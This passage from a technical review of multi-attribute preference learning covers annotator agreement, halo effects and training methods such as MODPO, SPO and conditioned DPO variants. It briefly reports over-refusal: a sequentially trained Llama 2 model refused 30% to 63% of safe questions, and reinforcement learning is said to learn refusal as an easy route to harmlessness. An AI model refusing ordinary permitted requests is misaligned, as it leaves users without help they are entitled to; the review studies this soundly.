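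Agreement on overall preferences can be higher still, and reached 0.89 in HelpSteer3-Preference, again after the developers discarded outlying judgements. The annotators often chose strong preferences, which raises kappa for the same reason.

In BeaverTails, agreement seems to have depended more on whether annotators labelled one response or compared two than on how broad the question was. Annotators agreed 81.7% of the time on whether a response was safe, but only 60.9% of the time on which of two responses was less harmful and 62.4% on which was more helpful. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement on each question, so the safety label achieved 63% of the possible improvement over chance, compared with 22% for the harmlessness ranking and 25% for the helpfulness ranking. The safety label and the harmlessness ranking concern the same attribute, but two responses that are both safe,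 or both unsafe, can be hard to rank.

The history of that safety label offers some support for asking narrow questions. At first, annotators judged safety and ranked the responses in a single step, and they disagreed with the researchers so often that much of the ranking data was unusable. Ji and colleagues then split the safety judgement into questions about 14 kinds of harm, including privacy violations and self-harm. In quality checks, annotators' agreement with the researchers rose by about 15%. However, the annotators were also gaining experience, and their managers were discussing problem cases with the researchers almost daily. The checks did not measure agreement between annotators.

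In UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of GPT-4's scores for four attributes and another on a single overall score from GPT-4, adding the same other data to both. Across four tests of human preference, the first model averaged 71.0% accuracy and the second 69.9%. Most of the gain came from one test, on which they scored 65.2% and 62.0%. Both models learned one number per response, so any benefit would come from measuring the attributes separately, not from optimising them separately. But GPT-4 saw four responses together when it scored the attributes and only one at a time when it gave overall scores. Cui and colleagues mention both scoring the attributes separately and seeing the responses together as possible explanations.

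### Halo effects

Annotators who like a response may give it high scores on every attribute. For example, they might rate a fluent answer as accurate without checking it. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the term to a 1920 paper by Edward Thorndike. In the extreme case, separate scores for five attributes would contain no more information than a single score.

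Correlated scores don't prove that there is a halo. Better models tend to write answers that are both clearer and more accurate, and the definitions of the attributes may overlap. One way to look for a halo is to ask whether the correlation is higher than the reliability of the scores allows. If κ is the agreement between two annotators, the reliability of an average over n annotators is approximately

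nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ)

In HelpSteer2, averaging the scores of three annotators with a κ of 0.79 gives a reliability of 0.92 for both helpfulness and correctness. If each annotator's errors on the two attributes were unrelated, the correlation between the averages could not exceed 0.92. It is 0.94, so annotators who overrate a response's correctness must also tend to overrate its helpfulness. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would an annotator missing a factual error and therefore scoring both attributes too high.

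The other three attributes are more distinct. Coherence shares about a quarter of its variance with helpfulness, and complexity and verbosity share almost none. By the same formula, their averages have reliabilities of about 0.7 to 0.8, so they aren't just noise. HelpSteer2's five scores may therefore measure about four distinct things. However, complexity and verbosity describe style, and a higher score on them isn't necessarily better.

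A more direct check compares scores from different people. Suppose an annotator's correctness scores have a correlation of 0.7 with their own clarity scores, but only 0.2 with another person's clarity scores. Since both people read the same text, the difference must come from the annotator's own view of the response. If the two people's correctness scores have a correlation of 0.6, well above 0.2, then correctness and clarity are distinct qualities that people can recognise.

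Pan and colleagues ran a similar check on MultiPref, using cases where at least one attribute favoured one response and none favoured the other. An annotator's overall verdict contradicted their own attribute judgements in only 0.6% of 2,707 such cases. When the attribute judgements were instead averaged from the other three annotators, the figure rose to 28.8%. Using one other annotator instead of an average produced a similar gap. This could reflect a halo effect, or annotators could see the same response differently and form their overall verdicts accordingly. In either case, when an annotator's attribute judgements all favour the same response, they mostly repeat that person's overall verdict.

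Judgements on separate attributes also tend to agree in HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare models on four criteria. In 78% of 30,425 comparisons, the person preferred one model on at least one criterion and the other model on none. If judgements on the four criteria were independent, and wins, losses and ties were equally common, this would happen only 37% of the time.

### Human and model annotators

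GPT-4 agreed with people on overall verdicts about as often as people agreed with each other. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of responses. GPT-4 matched an individual student 59.7% of the time, while two students matched each other about 56% of the time. Chance agreement would be 33% because ties were allowed. The researchers didn't publish agreement rates for separate attributes.

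Other work suggests that agreement on attributes is uneven. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that model judges correlated more strongly with people on the qualities where people agreed with each other, though this was partly because most responses got the same rating on some of the other qualities. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model and three people used the same four-part rubric to score work on three tasks. The correlation between the model's scores and the people's average was 0.58 for image generation, 0.17 for writing outreach messages and 0.16 for inventing acronyms. So a developer who has checked a model annotator on one task can't assume that it will work on another.

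Model judges can also miss conflicts between attributes. Pan and colleagues selected 23 MultiPref pairs on which all four human annotators saw the same conflict, and gave each pair to four model judges with the responses in both orders. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol marked no conflict and picked a clear winner in 16 of its 45 valid answers. Three smaller open models did so in 54% to 86% of theirs. A dataset labelled by these models would lack many of the conflicts that people see.

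It isn't clear whether LLMs are more prone to halo effects than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 LLM judges with trained human essay raters, using an analysis planned in advance. It measured halo as the correlation that remained between scores for different traits after fitting a statistical model. The LLMs averaged 0.26, while the human raters ranged from 0 to 0.26. But fitting the statistical model to humans and LLMs together reversed the result. On one set of essays, the two human raters had halo values of 0.36 and 0.47, compared with a median of 0.19 for the LLMs. The study concludes that halo figures calculated in different ways can't be compared.

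Irrelevant information can sway a model annotator. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a model assessed descriptions of businesses, and adding a sentence that named a famous investor or entrepreneur as a backer shifted its assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points.

The main advantage of models over human annotators is cost. BeaverTails paid its annotators roughly $7 to $9 an hour, after testing about 200 candidates to find 70. The researchers then rejected every batch of work for the first two weeks. In HelpSteer2, three people scored two responses on five attributes, giving 30 scores for each pair in the final dataset. The developers discarded about half of all annotations, so they collected roughly 60 scores for every pair they kept. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues paid about 0.6 cents for each GPT-3.5 Turbo score, which would pay for about three seconds of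 a BeaverTails annotator's time.

Human annotators are still useful for work that needs expertise. HelpSteer3-Preference required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and professional experience for programming. Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well models could replace such specialists, and noted that leading AI companies were still hiring them. They added that some model providers' terms restrict commercial use of labels generated by their models.

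### Written reasons and checklists

Annotators can explain their choices instead of scoring a fixed list of attributes. HelpSteer3-Preference asks for 10 to 50 words with each preference, and GPT-4 had to justify every score in UltraFeedback. In a written reason, annotators can mention a quality that the designers didn't think to list. But if they don't mention accuracy, the developer can't tell whether the responses were equally accurate or the annotators never checked. Free-form reasons are also harder to learn from, and training on them made the HelpSteer2 reward models worse.

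Another option is to choose the attributes separately for each task. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a language model described the qualities that mattered for each preference pair and wrote a guideline for judging it. People who checked 500 of these items gave both the qualities and the guidelines average ratings above 4 out of 5. They found the attributes sensible, but their ratings don't show that annotators would apply them consistently.

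Checklists turn attributes into yes-or-no questions. BeaverTails uses one for 14 kinds of harm, and HelpSteer2's form has boxes for incorrect information, missing information, repetition and contradictions. Pan and colleagues cite other checklist-based evaluation systems from 2025 and 2026.

Even when every question on a checklist has been answered, which response is better can depend on how the items are weighted, as it can with scores. In an example from Pan and colleagues, one answer about how to get to campus names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in at most 12 words. Each passes two of the four checklist items.

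If a developer asks for a winner without giving weights, a model may apply its own. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 pairs in which the criteria were known to conflict, showing each pair in both orders. The model named a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those its answer didn't include which criterion it had prioritised. When the instructions said not to name a winner if the criteria conflicted, it never named one. A developer can control the trade-off by storing the answers to the individual questions and applying the weights separately, instead of asking the model for a verdict.

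## How can several attributes enter the training loss?

After settling on a weight vector, a developer still needs a way to train on the judgements of separate attributes. DPO's loss accepts one chosen and one rejected response, and has no obvious place for several judgements on the same pair.

In the earlier pair, A scores (5, 2, 4) and B scores (3, 4, 3) for helpfulness, correctness and clarity. With weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the weighted totals are 3.0 for A and 3.6 for B. If the scores are the true rewards, the best model has an implicit reward difference of −0.6 between A and B, because DPO's objective depends only on the weighted sum. We can therefore judge a training method by whether it produces a model with this difference.

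### Three simple routes

The developer can combine each response's scores into a total before training, as *Apertus 1.5* did, and mark B as chosen because its total is higher. This needs no change to DPO. But the label doesn't record that B's lead was 0.6, so training widens the gap in B's favour without a target size.

Another option is to keep a set of labels for each attribute and weight the losses:

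loss = w₁ · loss₁ + … + w_K · loss_K

Here loss_k is the ordinary DPO loss on the labels for attribute k. Developers implicitly weight these losses whenever they mix datasets. As Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, the sampling ratio acts as the weight. Sampling three helpfulness pairs for every safety pair gives helpfulness a weight of 0.75.

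Weighting the losses is not the same as weighting the rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO matches the choice probabilities behind its data as closely as the model allows, with more weight on pairs that annotators compare more often. If one pair has labels for every attribute, the weighted loss is therefore lowest where

σ(d) = w₁ · P₁(A over B) + … + w_K · P_K(A over B)

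Here d is the implicit reward difference between A and B, and P_k is the probability that an annotator prefers A on attribute k. With gaps of 2, −2 and 1 on the three attributes, these probabilities are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.73. Their weighted average is 0.39, which gives d = −0.43, fairly close to the weighted sum of the gaps, −0.6. If A's error were much worse and the correctness gap were −8, the weighted sum would fall to −4.2, but minimising the weighted loss would give d = −0.74. The weighted loss responds less because it depends on the probability that an annotator prefers A on correctness, which is already 0.12 and cannot fall below 0, however serious the error.

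The third method, called DPO soups, trains one model per attribute with DPO and averages the models' parameters using the weight vector. It adapts an idea from reinforcement learning, and changing the weight vector requires no new training. There is some reason to expect it to work. If π_k is the best model for attribute k alone, then multiplying the models' probabilities together, each raised to the power w_k, and rescaling them to sum to one gives exactly the best model for the weighted sum. Averaging parameters approximates this if log probabilities change roughly linearly between the models, but this is not guaranteed.

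*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) compared the first two routes on UltraFeedback's four attributes, using models with 0.5 and 2.6 billion parameters. One version of each model was trained on labels based on summed scores, and the other with four equally weighted losses. GPT-4o compared their answers with the best response in the dataset. On each attribute, the two versions' net win rates (wins minus losses) differed by at most 2.2 points. For the larger model, neither version was significantly better than the starting model on any attribute, so the test was unlikely to reveal a difference between them. UltraFeedback's attributes also overlap considerably, so using separate losses has little to gain.

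### Deriving MODPO

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced a loss that aims at the weighted sum itself. They call it multi-objective direct preference optimisation, or MODPO. The derivation starts from the best model for the weighted reward, π_w, and solves for the reward as DPO does:

w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y) = β log[ π_w(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z_w(x)

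Nobody has labelled pairs according to this weighted sum, so it can't go straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. But annotators have labelled pairs on at least one attribute, k. Moving the other attributes to the right-hand side and dividing by w_k gives that attribute's reward:

r_k(x, y) = (1/w_k) · ( β log[ π_w(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − Σ_{i≠k} w_i r_i(x, y) + β log Z_w(x) )

The term with Z_w(x) is the same for both responses and cancels, as in DPO. If the annotator preferred A on attribute k, the loss is

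loss = −log σ( d / w_k − m ), where m = (1/w_k) · Σ_{i≠k} w_i · [ r_i(x, A) − r_i(x, B) ]

Training uses only the pairs labelled on attribute k. Reward models trained beforehand on the other attributes supply the margin m. The margin is positive if A is also better on those attributes, so the model has to favour A more strongly to reach the same loss, and negative if A is worse on them, so a weaker preference is enough. When attribute k has all the weight, the margin disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO. The change takes two extra lines of code in Zhou and colleagues' implementation. RDPO's margin, described earlier, comes from the same algebra, with a rating replacing the other attributes.

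Because the loss divides by w_k, the labelled attribute can't have a weight of zero, and a small weight makes the loss very steep. The weights also mean little unless the rewards are in comparable units. If the correctness model produced gaps twice as large, the weighted difference between A and B would be −1.8 instead of −0.6 with the same weights. Reward models trained on choices give larger gaps where annotators agree more, so an attribute on which people agree easily can count for more than its nominal weight.

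### How the loss can favour B when the label favours A

Suppose the developer trains on helpfulness labels, so that k is helpfulness and the annotator chose A. The margin is

m = (1/0.2) · [ 0.6 · (2 − 4) + 0.2 · (4 − 3) ] = 5 · (−1.2 + 0.2) = −5

and the loss is −log σ(5d + 5). If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a helpfulness gap of 2, annotators choose A 88% of the time. With many labels for the pair, the average loss is lowest when the model reproduces that frequency, which requires 5d + 5 = 2 and therefore d = −0.6. This is exactly the weighted score difference. The model therefore favours B, although most of the labels favour A.

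The pull towards B comes entirely from the annotators who disagreed. At the start of training, when d is zero, each label for A pushes d up with a force of 5 · σ(−5), or 0.03, and each label for B pushes it down with a force of 5 · σ(5), or 4.97. Out of 100 labels, the 88 for A have a combined force of about 3, and the 12 for B about 60.

A single label can't determine this optimum. If the dataset has only one label for the pair, and that label is A, the loss keeps falling as d rises, so training pushes the model away from −0.6. At the start, this push is only about a fifteenth as strong as ordinary DPO's, but it is in the wrong direction. As Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) point out in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, a margin only shifts the starting point and doesn't stop the gap from growing.

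Most datasets have one label per pair, so MODPO has to learn the right trade-off from similar pairs, some of which have the opposite label. This could work well with noisy human labels, but it should work less well when a judge model always picks the response with the higher score, because the labels then lack the disagreement that the loss depends on.

The choice of labelled attribute doesn't affect the theoretical optimum, but it could matter in practice. If annotators label correctness, they usually choose B. The margin in B's favour is then −1, and with many labels the optimum is again a lead of 0.6 for B. This time, even a single typical label pushes the model towards B, with a force of 0.45. This suggests using labels for the attribute with the most weight. However, in Zhou and colleagues' test, swapping the roles of helpfulness and harmlessness made little difference.

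Zhou and colleagues also describe a version for attributes that have scores but no preference labels. It puts every attribute into the margin and assigns the labels at random. Because random labels favour neither response, the optimum is d = m, the weighted score difference. A developer could get the same result without randomness by including each pair twice, with each response labelled as chosen once.

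### Comparing methods by their Pareto fronts

A single win rate can hide a gain on one attribute and a loss on another, so researchers train a model for each of several weight vectors and plot the models' scores, with one axis per attribute. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, give the standard definition of dominance, in which one solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front. If one method's front lies beyond another's everywhere, the first method is better whatever the weights.

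Zhou and colleagues drew such fronts for two tasks. The first used a 7-billion-parameter model and 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared MODPO with DPO soups, weighted losses, and multi-objective RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning to maximise a weighted sum of reward-model scores. In a controlled version of the task, two existing reward models relabelled the data and graded the results, so the true rewards were known.

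MODPO's front was better than those of DPO soups and weighted losses at both values of β tested. Zhou and colleagues suggest that learning two attributes at once from noisy labels makes weighted losses less effective. The different optimum described above may be another reason, since BeaverTails labels the same pairs on both attributes. Compared with reinforcement learning, MODPO was generally better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness, perhaps because a model trained with reinforcement learning easily learns to refuse to answer, which is harmless. With the original human labels and GPT models as judges, MODPO again had a better front than reinforcement learning.

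The second task was answering questions from a Wikipedia passage. Its dataset, QA-Feedback, contains overall preferences and annotations of irrelevant, incorrect and missing information. Zhou and colleagues combined the overall preference with one kind of error at a time, and also with relevance and factuality together. In both cases, MODPO consistently beat reinforcement learning at a similar distance from the reference model. But the reward models that graded these answers were also used in training, so the results show that MODPO maximised those scores, not that people would prefer its answers. When factuality had a high weight, some models learned to avoid errors by copying the passage.

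| GPU hours to train one language model | BeaverTails | QA-Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 13.8 | 34.0 |

MODPO used less than a third of the computation that reinforcement learning did. The saving grows with the number of weight vectors, because each vector requires its own model, while the reward models used to compute the margin are trained only once. Training six models on BeaverTails would take about 24 hours with MODPO and 83 with reinforcement learning.

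These fronts somewhat overstate how well every method performs. Zhou and colleagues tested each model every tenth of an epoch and left out results that weren't on any front. With enough noisy measurements, some checkpoints will land beyond the true front by luck, and this is more likely for a method with more checkpoints.

### Training on one attribute after another

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, avoid separate reward models by training in rounds. Their method, SPO, starts with ordinary DPO on the first attribute, which turns the starting model π₀ into π₁. The second round maximises the reward for the second attribute while keeping the model close to π₁ and the first reward above a threshold. The best model for this problem is

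π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) · exp( [ α r₁(x, y) + r₂(x, y) ] / β ) / Z₂(x)

where α sets how strongly the second round protects the first attribute. The same steps as in DPO then give

loss = −log σ( d₂ − α d₁ )

Here d₁ is the implicit reward difference the model learned in the first round, and d₂ is the difference it is learning now, measured against π₁. The term α d₁ acts as a margin, so a pair has more influence when the two attributes agree and less when they conflict.

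SPO is closer to MODPO than it looks. Since π₁ is π₀ multiplied by an exponential of r₁/β, the second model can be written in terms of the first:

π₂(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( [ (1 + α) r₁(x, y) + r₂(x, y) ] / β )

This is the best model for a weighted sum in which the first attribute counts 1 + α times as much as the second. Lou and colleagues use α = 0.1, which corresponds to weights of about 52% and 48%. The two-round SPO loss is a MODPO loss with these weights and a rescaled β. The first model's implicit reward supplies the margin, and Zhou and colleagues use this kind of margin in their BeaverTails experiments. The main remaining difference is that SPO continues training from π₁.

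The formula also implies that ordinary DPO on one attribute and then another, with α at zero, should weight both equally and not forget the first, but in practice the model forgot much of it. Lou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on helpfulness and then harmlessness, using data altered to include harmless but unhelpful refusals. Reward models from an earlier project graded the results.

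| α | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 2.29 |
| 0.05 | 6.53 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 6.82 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 6.93 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 7.13 | −1.42 |

This probably happens, again, because the theory assumes labels in the right proportions. If every harmlessness label favours the refusal, the second round widens the gap between the refusal and the other response without limit, and eventually overrides what the first round taught. On 200 safe questions, the model trained without protection refused 30% to 63% of the time, depending on the epoch, while SPO never refused.

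Lou and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare SPO with several DPO models. The table shows SPO's win rate for helpfulness on AlpacaEval and for harmlessness on a set of safety questions.

| Opponent | Helpfulness, 7B | Harmlessness, 7B | Helpfulness, 13B | Harmlessness, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness only | 47.7% | 65.8% | 44.1% | 77.6% |
| DPO on harmlessness only | 68.6% | 46.3% | 66.3% | 51.0% |
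| DPO on one attribute, then the other | 78.0% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 54.3% |
| DPO on one combined label | 77.9% | 55.4% | 59.0% | 60.0% |

SPO nearly matched each specialist on the specialist's own attribute and clearly beat it on the other. It also scored higher on both attributes than DPO trained on a combined label, but this is weak evidence for optimising the attributes separately, because the combined label was poor. It prioritised harmlessness, and when both responses were harmless, the winner was chosen at random. A fairer baseline would have broken the tie with the available helpfulness label.

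Averaging the parameters of the two specialists produced a model that favoured harmlessness over helpfulness. SPO beat it 79.0% of the time on helpfulness but only 41.2% of the time on harmlessness. Lou and colleagues suspect that the harmless specialist dominated the average because refusals follow a simpler pattern than helpful answers.

With more rounds, the order of training sets the weights. For four attributes and α = 0.1, the formula gives relative weights of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1. Lou and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer2's helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity, in that order. Against unprotected sequential DPO, SPO won 55% to 58% of comparisons on the first three attributes and 49% on verbosity. These gains are much smaller than on the altered safety data, where the researchers had deliberately made the conflict severe.

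### How the methods compare in other hands

Huang and colleagues tested several of these methods while developing one of their own. They trained a Llama 3 model on a mix of safety and helpfulness data, then measured how often it responded harmlessly to dangerous requests and how often it won on AlpacaEval.

| Method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
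| DPO on the mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| DPO soups | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| RSDPO-W | 94.0% | 70.1% |

MODPO dominated both simpler methods, as its developers also found. When Huang and colleagues added truthfulness as a third attribute, MODPO and SPO always produced more harmless but less truthful responses than DPO across two models and two datasets. Their average scores were higher only because the gains in harmlessness were larger than the losses on other attributes. The comparison includes only one result per method, so it can't show whether DPO with different weights would have reached the same balance.

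The last row of the table suggests that the choice of pairs can matter more than the loss. RSDPO-W, which builds its preference pairs by sampling and filtering responses, raised harmlessness far more than MODPO did but somewhat reduced helpfulness. Huang and colleagues' own method, MORA, rewrites prompts so that a good answer has to be both safe and helpful, then trains with ordinary DPO. It reached 96.5% and 79.1% when 5,856 of these synthetic examples replaced the pure safety data.

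### Adjusting the weights during training

When attributes conflict, a step that lowers the weighted loss may make one attribute worse even though another step would have improved them all. Some methods therefore compute a separate gradient for each attribute's DPO loss and use these gradients to look for a better update direction. These methods don't need reward models. Chen and colleagues regard MODPO's need for them as a drawback.

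Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, starts from the weighted gradient and searches nearby for the direction that most improves whichever attribute would gain least. It then caps each attribute's weight in the correction at the weight the user gave it. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety tasks. However, their convergence proof shows that training ends at a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss, so RACO may take a better path to a better point, but it doesn't replace the weighted sum.

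MGDA-Decoupled calculates its own weights at each step, so the developer does not have to choose them. It gives more weight to attributes whose losses seem further from their minimum. On the larger of the two models Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested, it was the only method to improve the overall net win rate significantly, by 2.3 points. But the trade-off it makes between attributes depends on how hard each one is to learn, which has little to do with how much users value it.

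### Someone still has to choose the weights

MODPO and SPO maximise a weighted sum of rewards, loss weighting minimises a weighted sum of losses, and soups take a weighted average of parameters. Critics object that a weighted sum can't reach every point on the Pareto front. Suppose three models score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two attributes. No model dominates another, yet no weights make the third model the best. If the weights sum to 1, its weighted score is always 4, while one of the others always scores at least 5.

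The objection is weaker for language models than for most systems, because their outputs are random. A model that half the time behaved like the first and otherwise like the second would average (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). So if we consider average rewards and the model is flexible enough to mix behaviours in this way, each point on the front can be reached with some set of weights. But a user who wants every answer to be reasonably safe and helpful won't be satisfied by a model that alternates between dangerous answers and refusals. A rule that scores each response by its weakest attribute would suit that user better. *MINT* (2026) selects preference pairs in roughly this way and needs no weights, although it still has to treat a point on one attribute as equivalent to a point on another.

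Finding suitable weights is a more practical problem. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced points on the front. In SPO, for example, raising α from 0 to 0.05 added 5.1 to the helpfulness reward, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.7 added only 0.6. A developer may have to train several models to find an acceptable balance, unless the model can take the weights as an input at inference.

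Thresholds may be easier to choose than weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) maximises one attribute while keeping the others above set levels. On four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one version of this method scored higher than MODPO on both attributes in all 16 comparisons. Agnihotri argues that MODPO and soups are limited because they reduce the attributes to one combined reward. In standard constrained optimisation, however, the best model under a threshold on an average reward is also the best model for some weighted sum, with a larger weight for a stricter threshold. The developer still has to choose the threshold, such as a minimum level of safety, but training finds the weight.

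## Can one model serve people who weigh the attributes differently?

A fixed set of weights or thresholds gives every user the same compromise between attributes. But a lawyer may want every exception spelled out, while a student may prefer a short, clear answer. Training a separate model for each weight vector would suit them both, but it soon takes too much compute as attributes are added. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weight vectors for two attributes, 66 for three and 286 for four. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, training 11 models with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning took 102 GPU hours.

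The clearest reason to keep attributes separate is to serve users who weigh them differently. *One Model for All* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which optimises a model for one fixed preference, from controllability, the model's ability to change its behaviour consistently when users state different preferences.

### Making the weights an input

Each weight vector w has its own best model. To reproduce all of these models, a single controllable model takes w as an extra input and computes π(y | x, w) instead of π(y | x).

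At each training step, the developer draws a new weight vector at random and works out which response is better under those weights. The weights usually come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of numbers that sum to one. Its parameter α controls whether most draws spread the weight fairly evenly (α above 1) or concentrate it on a few attributes (α below 1).

In the earlier pair, A wins with equal weights on helpfulness, correctness and clarity, and B wins with weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). A model can learn both preferences if it receives the weights as input. Otherwise, it can only learn an average of them.

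### λ-DPO: mixing preferences over a list

λ-DPO, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, changes the training target with the weights, which they call λ. It starts with several responses to each prompt and a probability distribution over those responses for each attribute. One way to get this from scores is a softmax, which gives each response a share proportional to e raised to its score. λ-DPO then averages the distributions using the weights:

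p_λ(y_i) = λ₁p₁(y_i) + … + λ_m p_m(y_i)

Suppose a third response, E, scores (4, 3, 2), alongside A with (5, 2, 4) and B with (3, 4, 3).

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Clarity | Mixture, equal weights | Mixture, weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| E | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

This mixture differs from a softmax of the weighted scores. With the second set of weights, A and E both total 3.0, but the mixture gives A 1.5 times E's probability because A scores highest on two attributes and E on none.

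The last step fits the model to the mixture. If s₁, …, s_N are the implicit rewards of the N responses, the loss is

loss = − Σ_i p_λ(y_i) · log[ exp(s_i) / ( exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_N) ) ]

At the start of training, the model gives each response a share of one third. With the second set of weights, the loss pushes B up with a force of 0.13, E down with 0.12 and A down with 0.01. The loss is lowest when the model's shares equal the mixture, where B leads A by 0.38. Unlike ordinary DPO, it doesn't widen the gap indefinitely.

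Changing the attribute weights λ after training has no effect on the model, although Sun and colleagues write that users could personalise it this way. The weights appear only in the target, and the model never receives them. The loss is also linear in λ, so its average over random weights equals the loss at the average weights. Drawing λ uniformly therefore trains the same model as fixing equal weights, apart from random variation.

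The experiments don't test steering. Sun and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | SimPO | DPO | λ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 43.7% | 43.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen, 1.8B | 36.8% | 36.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 59.2% | 58.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2, 7B | 60.3% | 60.5% | 61.5% |

On the smallest model, λ-DPO kept most of its gain over DPO even with all the weight on a single attribute, averaging 45.5% to 45.8%. Training on graded lists instead of pairs therefore probably explains most of the gain. Equal weights gave a higher overall average only because of WSC273, a 273-question test on which the equal-weight model got 11 to 13 more questions right than the single-attribute models. On the other five benchmarks, every single-attribute model had a slightly higher average than the equal-weight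 model.

Sun and colleagues raised the average to 46.8% by drawing the weight vector λ more often from regions where they predicted good results. They made those predictions with a 15-coefficient polynomial fitted to only five results from the same benchmarks. The ten weight vectors in their example average about (0.20, 0.23, 0.32, 0.25), so training with them is, in expectation, the same as training with those average weights fixed.

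### HyperDPO: a small network that carries the weights

*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), originally called HyperDPO, uses a listwise loss of the same form as λ-DPO's. It also gives the model the attribute weights as input, which λ-DPO does not.

A language model reads tokens, so the researchers needed a way to give it the attribute weights, which are a vector of real numbers. They put eight trainable "virtual tokens" in front of the prompt. A small network turns the attribute weights into two matrices, whose product is a mask that scales each number in the virtual tokens. Changing the attribute weights changes this prefix, while the rest of the model stays the same.

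Ren and colleagues tested the method on a safety dataset with two attributes. They compared fronts by hypervolume, which here is the area between the front and a fixed reference point. A larger area is better.

| Method | GPT-2: hypervolume | GPT-2: training hours | Alpaca-7B: hypervolume | Alpaca-7B: training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model per weight vector, with weighted losses | 0.177 | 4.2 | 0.169 | 26.2 |
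| DPO soups | 0.184 | 0.8 | 0.143 | 4.8 |
| One model that receives the weights | 0.194 | 0.4 | 0.169 | 2.4 |

At the larger model size, one conditioned model matched 11 separate models in about an eleventh of the time. However, the comparison measured loss on held-out preference data, not the quality of the responses the models wrote. Like other weighted losses, the method also tends to underweight severe faults.

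Without any retraining, users could in principle choose how far the model departs from the reference model (set by β in training) as well as the balance between attributes. The best model's log ratios are proportional to 1/β, so halving every log ratio has the same effect as training with β doubled. Ren and colleagues confirmed this on a web-search ranking task.

### Writing the weights in the prompt

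A simpler approach is to state the weights in words. Directional Preference Alignment, the method from *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, does this without DPO. It samples several responses, keeps those with high weighted rewards and trains the model to imitate them. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) instead puts a desired level of each attribute in the prompt, first for supervised fine-tuning and then for DPO. Levels may be easier to understand than weights, but a user can ask for a combination that no response achieves. The method also needs scores on every attribute for every training response.

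Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, avoid that requirement by scoring new responses during training. Their method, MO-ODPO, draws a weight vector, adds it to the start of the prompt and samples two responses from the current model. Reward models then score both responses on each attribute. These reward models don't take the weights as input and can be trained on separate datasets. MO-ODPO labels the response with the higher weighted total as chosen and updates the model with an ordinary DPO step.

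The researchers trained small PaLM 2 models to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, and summary quality against factual consistency. MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of every baseline except soups of specialists trained with online DPO. Those soups scored higher on each single attribute but made worse trade-offs at intermediate weightings. A Gemini model also compared responses, counting a win when one was better on one attribute and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15 points higher than those of competing methods.

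With a low α, the dialogue model could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. The summarisation model had trouble with a high α instead, producing much the same responses regardless of the weights.

MO-ODPO may also depend heavily on the starting model. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reimplemented it with Llama 2 7B and found that the front stayed collapsed, with more training improving the responses but not spreading them out. Each label records only which response has the higher weighted total, so if a model's responses to a prompt don't differ in how they trade off the attributes, changing the weights doesn't change the label. The original experiments used a larger model, trained for longer and updated all of its parameters, so this result doesn't refute them.

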